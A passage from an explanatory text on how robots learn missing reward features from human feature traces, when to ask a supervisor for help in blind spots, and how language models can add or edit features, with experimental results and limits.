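4. The robot adds the feature with a weight of 0 and goes back to the original push. It updates the weight of whichever feature the push changed most, usually the new one, and plans a new path.

The network learns from comparisons between states, using the standard preference formula with φ(s) in place of a run's total reward. Within a trace, each state should rank above all later ones. The starting states of different traces should tie, and so should the final states. Ten traces of 39 states each provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties, which helps explain why the network can learn from so few traces. Because ties are rare, Bobu and colleagues give them extra weight in training.

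They taught a physical arm six features and checked each one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the one that penalised passing between two objects.

Bobu and colleagues mainly compared their method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes a person's demonstrations of the whole task likely. They gave both methods the known features and gave the baseline more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration compared with 39 per trace. In three tasks, each with one feature missing, the rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. These rewards also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points.

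One likely reason is that a good demonstration avoids the space above the laptop, so it contains little information about how bad that space is, whereas a feature trace starts there. A demonstration also combines information about which features matter and how much each one matters, while a trace deals with a single feature.

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a cursor. The resulting features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's features was not statistically significant, but a sample this small cannot show that the two were equally good. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than those the comparison method learned, even though that method used expert demonstrations on the real arm.

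These results are encouraging, but the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a home, the person would have to work out what the robot was missing. That is easy when the missing feature is distance from a laptop, but Bobu and colleagues point out that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches each feature separately with traces, then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

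### Careless pushes and missing signals

A clumsy push can look like evidence of a missing feature. Suppose the person wants the cup lower but is standing at an awkward angle, and pushes 1 down and 3 sideways. The robot's estimate of β is 0.11, the same as if the person were trying to move the cup away from something the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

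Twelve people were asked to demonstrate keeping the cup close to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best path goes straight down and then stays just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Although the robot had the right feature, it could not identify it clearly from one demonstration, but it could from all 12.

Asking for feature traces is a fairly safe response to a false alarm, because the person can say that nothing is missing. Ignoring the push is riskier, because the person may have to repeat a valid correction several times. A deliberate push can also be mistaken if the person misjudges what the arm is doing, as the people who watched the hovering claw did.

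The opposite error occurs when one of the robot's existing features happens to explain the correction. In another test, participants moved the cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, some of their paths also avoided a laptop, which the robot had a feature for. The robot concluded with high confidence that those participants wanted to protect the laptop.

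Adding features in advance makes this error more likely. If the robot in the two-dimensional example also had a feature for sideways position, no other push would have the same effect on its features as the person's push. Then ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² would be zero and the confidence infinite, whatever the person meant. A robot with many features therefore needs many varied corrections to discover that one is missing.

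The robot's sensors also limit what it can learn, and more traces cannot overcome this limit. Suppose the person wants the arm to avoid the laptop only when the cup is full, but the robot cannot sense whether the cup is full. Full and empty cups then produce the same inputs, so if the person marks the space above the laptop as 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one, the network can only learn a value in between. The robot may then take too many risks with full cups and make needless detours with empty ones.

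Having too many inputs also caused problems in the feature-trace experiments. Bobu and colleagues could describe the arm and the objects around it with up to 97 numbers, but much of this information was redundant, and the network often learned accidental correlations, much like the reward models that learned to assign high reward to a fast-spinning arm. They got better results by giving the network either 27 positions or the orientation of the hand. For the feature about passing between two objects, cutting the input to the nine relevant positions let the network learn the fine detail it had missed.

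### Learning where to ask for help

A robot that cannot sense whether the cup is full could still learn when to ask a human. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) propose this in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* for agents trained in simulators that leave something out. In their example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances does not distinguish an ambulance from other traffic on a real road, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. Retraining the policy would not fix this because the car's observations are the same in both cases, a problem called state aliasing.

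They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it. The agent learns to predict blind spots in four steps:

1. It collects feedback on its actions in the real environment, either from corrections, where a supervisor stops it before a serious mistake, or by comparing its own choices with a supervisor's demonstration.
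2. It estimates how reliable the feedback is and combines the labels for each state.
3. It trains a classifier to predict which other states are blind spots. Blind spots are rare, so the training data includes extra copies of them.
4. When the classifier predicts a blind spot, the agent asks the supervisor what to do.

The second step is necessary because a single correction proves that a state is a blind spot, but an approval does not prove that it is safe. If one in ten of the real situations behind a state includes an ambulance, there is a 35% chance that the first ten labels will all be approvals. Demonstrations add a different kind of noise, since the agent and the supervisor may choose different actions that are both acceptable.

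Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In their version of FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes and must stay low near copper ones, but the agent cannot observe what the pipes are made of. The table shows the reward and how often the agent asked for help. The strict supervisor accepted only the best action, and the lenient one objected only to more serious mistakes.

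| Agent | Reward, strict | Asked, strict | Reward, lenient | Asked, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, then checked each difference | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

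Corrections worked best with each supervisor, although the agent still lost far more reward than one that always asked. Surprisingly, the last row shows that checking the differences gave the agent more accurate labels, but with the lenient supervisor it did worse than an agent that never asked. The demonstrations showed the bird flying low from the start. The agent would have flown higher, and the lenient supervisor approved of that early on, when it was not yet dangerous. The agent then flew up to heights that no demonstration had covered, where it had not learned to ask.

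The supervisor was a program, so the results do not show how well human supervisors would do. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, an ambulance might be larger than most cars. In the other game, harmful fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen, which the agent could already observe. If full and empty cups turn up at random, the robot has no such clue, and the method can only make it ask for help whenever it comes near the laptop.

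### Naming features in words

More recent work uses language to save the person some of this effort. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that the robot has but people forget to demonstrate. When people try to control a feature, it varies little between demonstrations. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot compares the variation with what it would expect in each case, names the doubtful feature in a short sentence, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

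Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed them its current behaviour. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the learning algorithm, which gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. The robot was also set up to name the right feature every time, so the study did not test whether it could detect the gap. The robot would not be able to identify a feature that was missing from its list.

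A language model can write a new feature from what a person says. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that takes typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they do not, it writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop. It then infers whether the person probably has a broader concern, and may extend the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

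The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods in seven small grid-world scenarios. The table shows four of the scenarios. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| Method | Add a feature | Broaden a feature | Remove a feature | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features (ALGAE) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a full list and removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
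| Rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scenarios were built around the three kinds of edit that FLEX makes, which favours FLEX. But FLEX also did best in longer simulated tasks with a robot arm, where the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The 12 participants in a user study rated it significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically.

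*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model, in this case to mark which parts of the state are relevant to an instruction and to clarify ambiguous instructions. The reward model can then learn to ignore the parts marked as irrelevant, which could help with the accidental correlations that affected the feature-trace networks.

Typing a sentence is much easier than recording ten traces, but the robot then depends on the language model's guesses about what people usually want. According to the FLEX paper, these guesses work for common preferences but fail for personal or unusual ones. For example, someone might want the arm to avoid their laptop but not mind it passing over an old phone. If the language model removes a feature that the person still cares about, the robot again has a correction it cannot explain. The code the language model writes is also limited to what the robot can sense.
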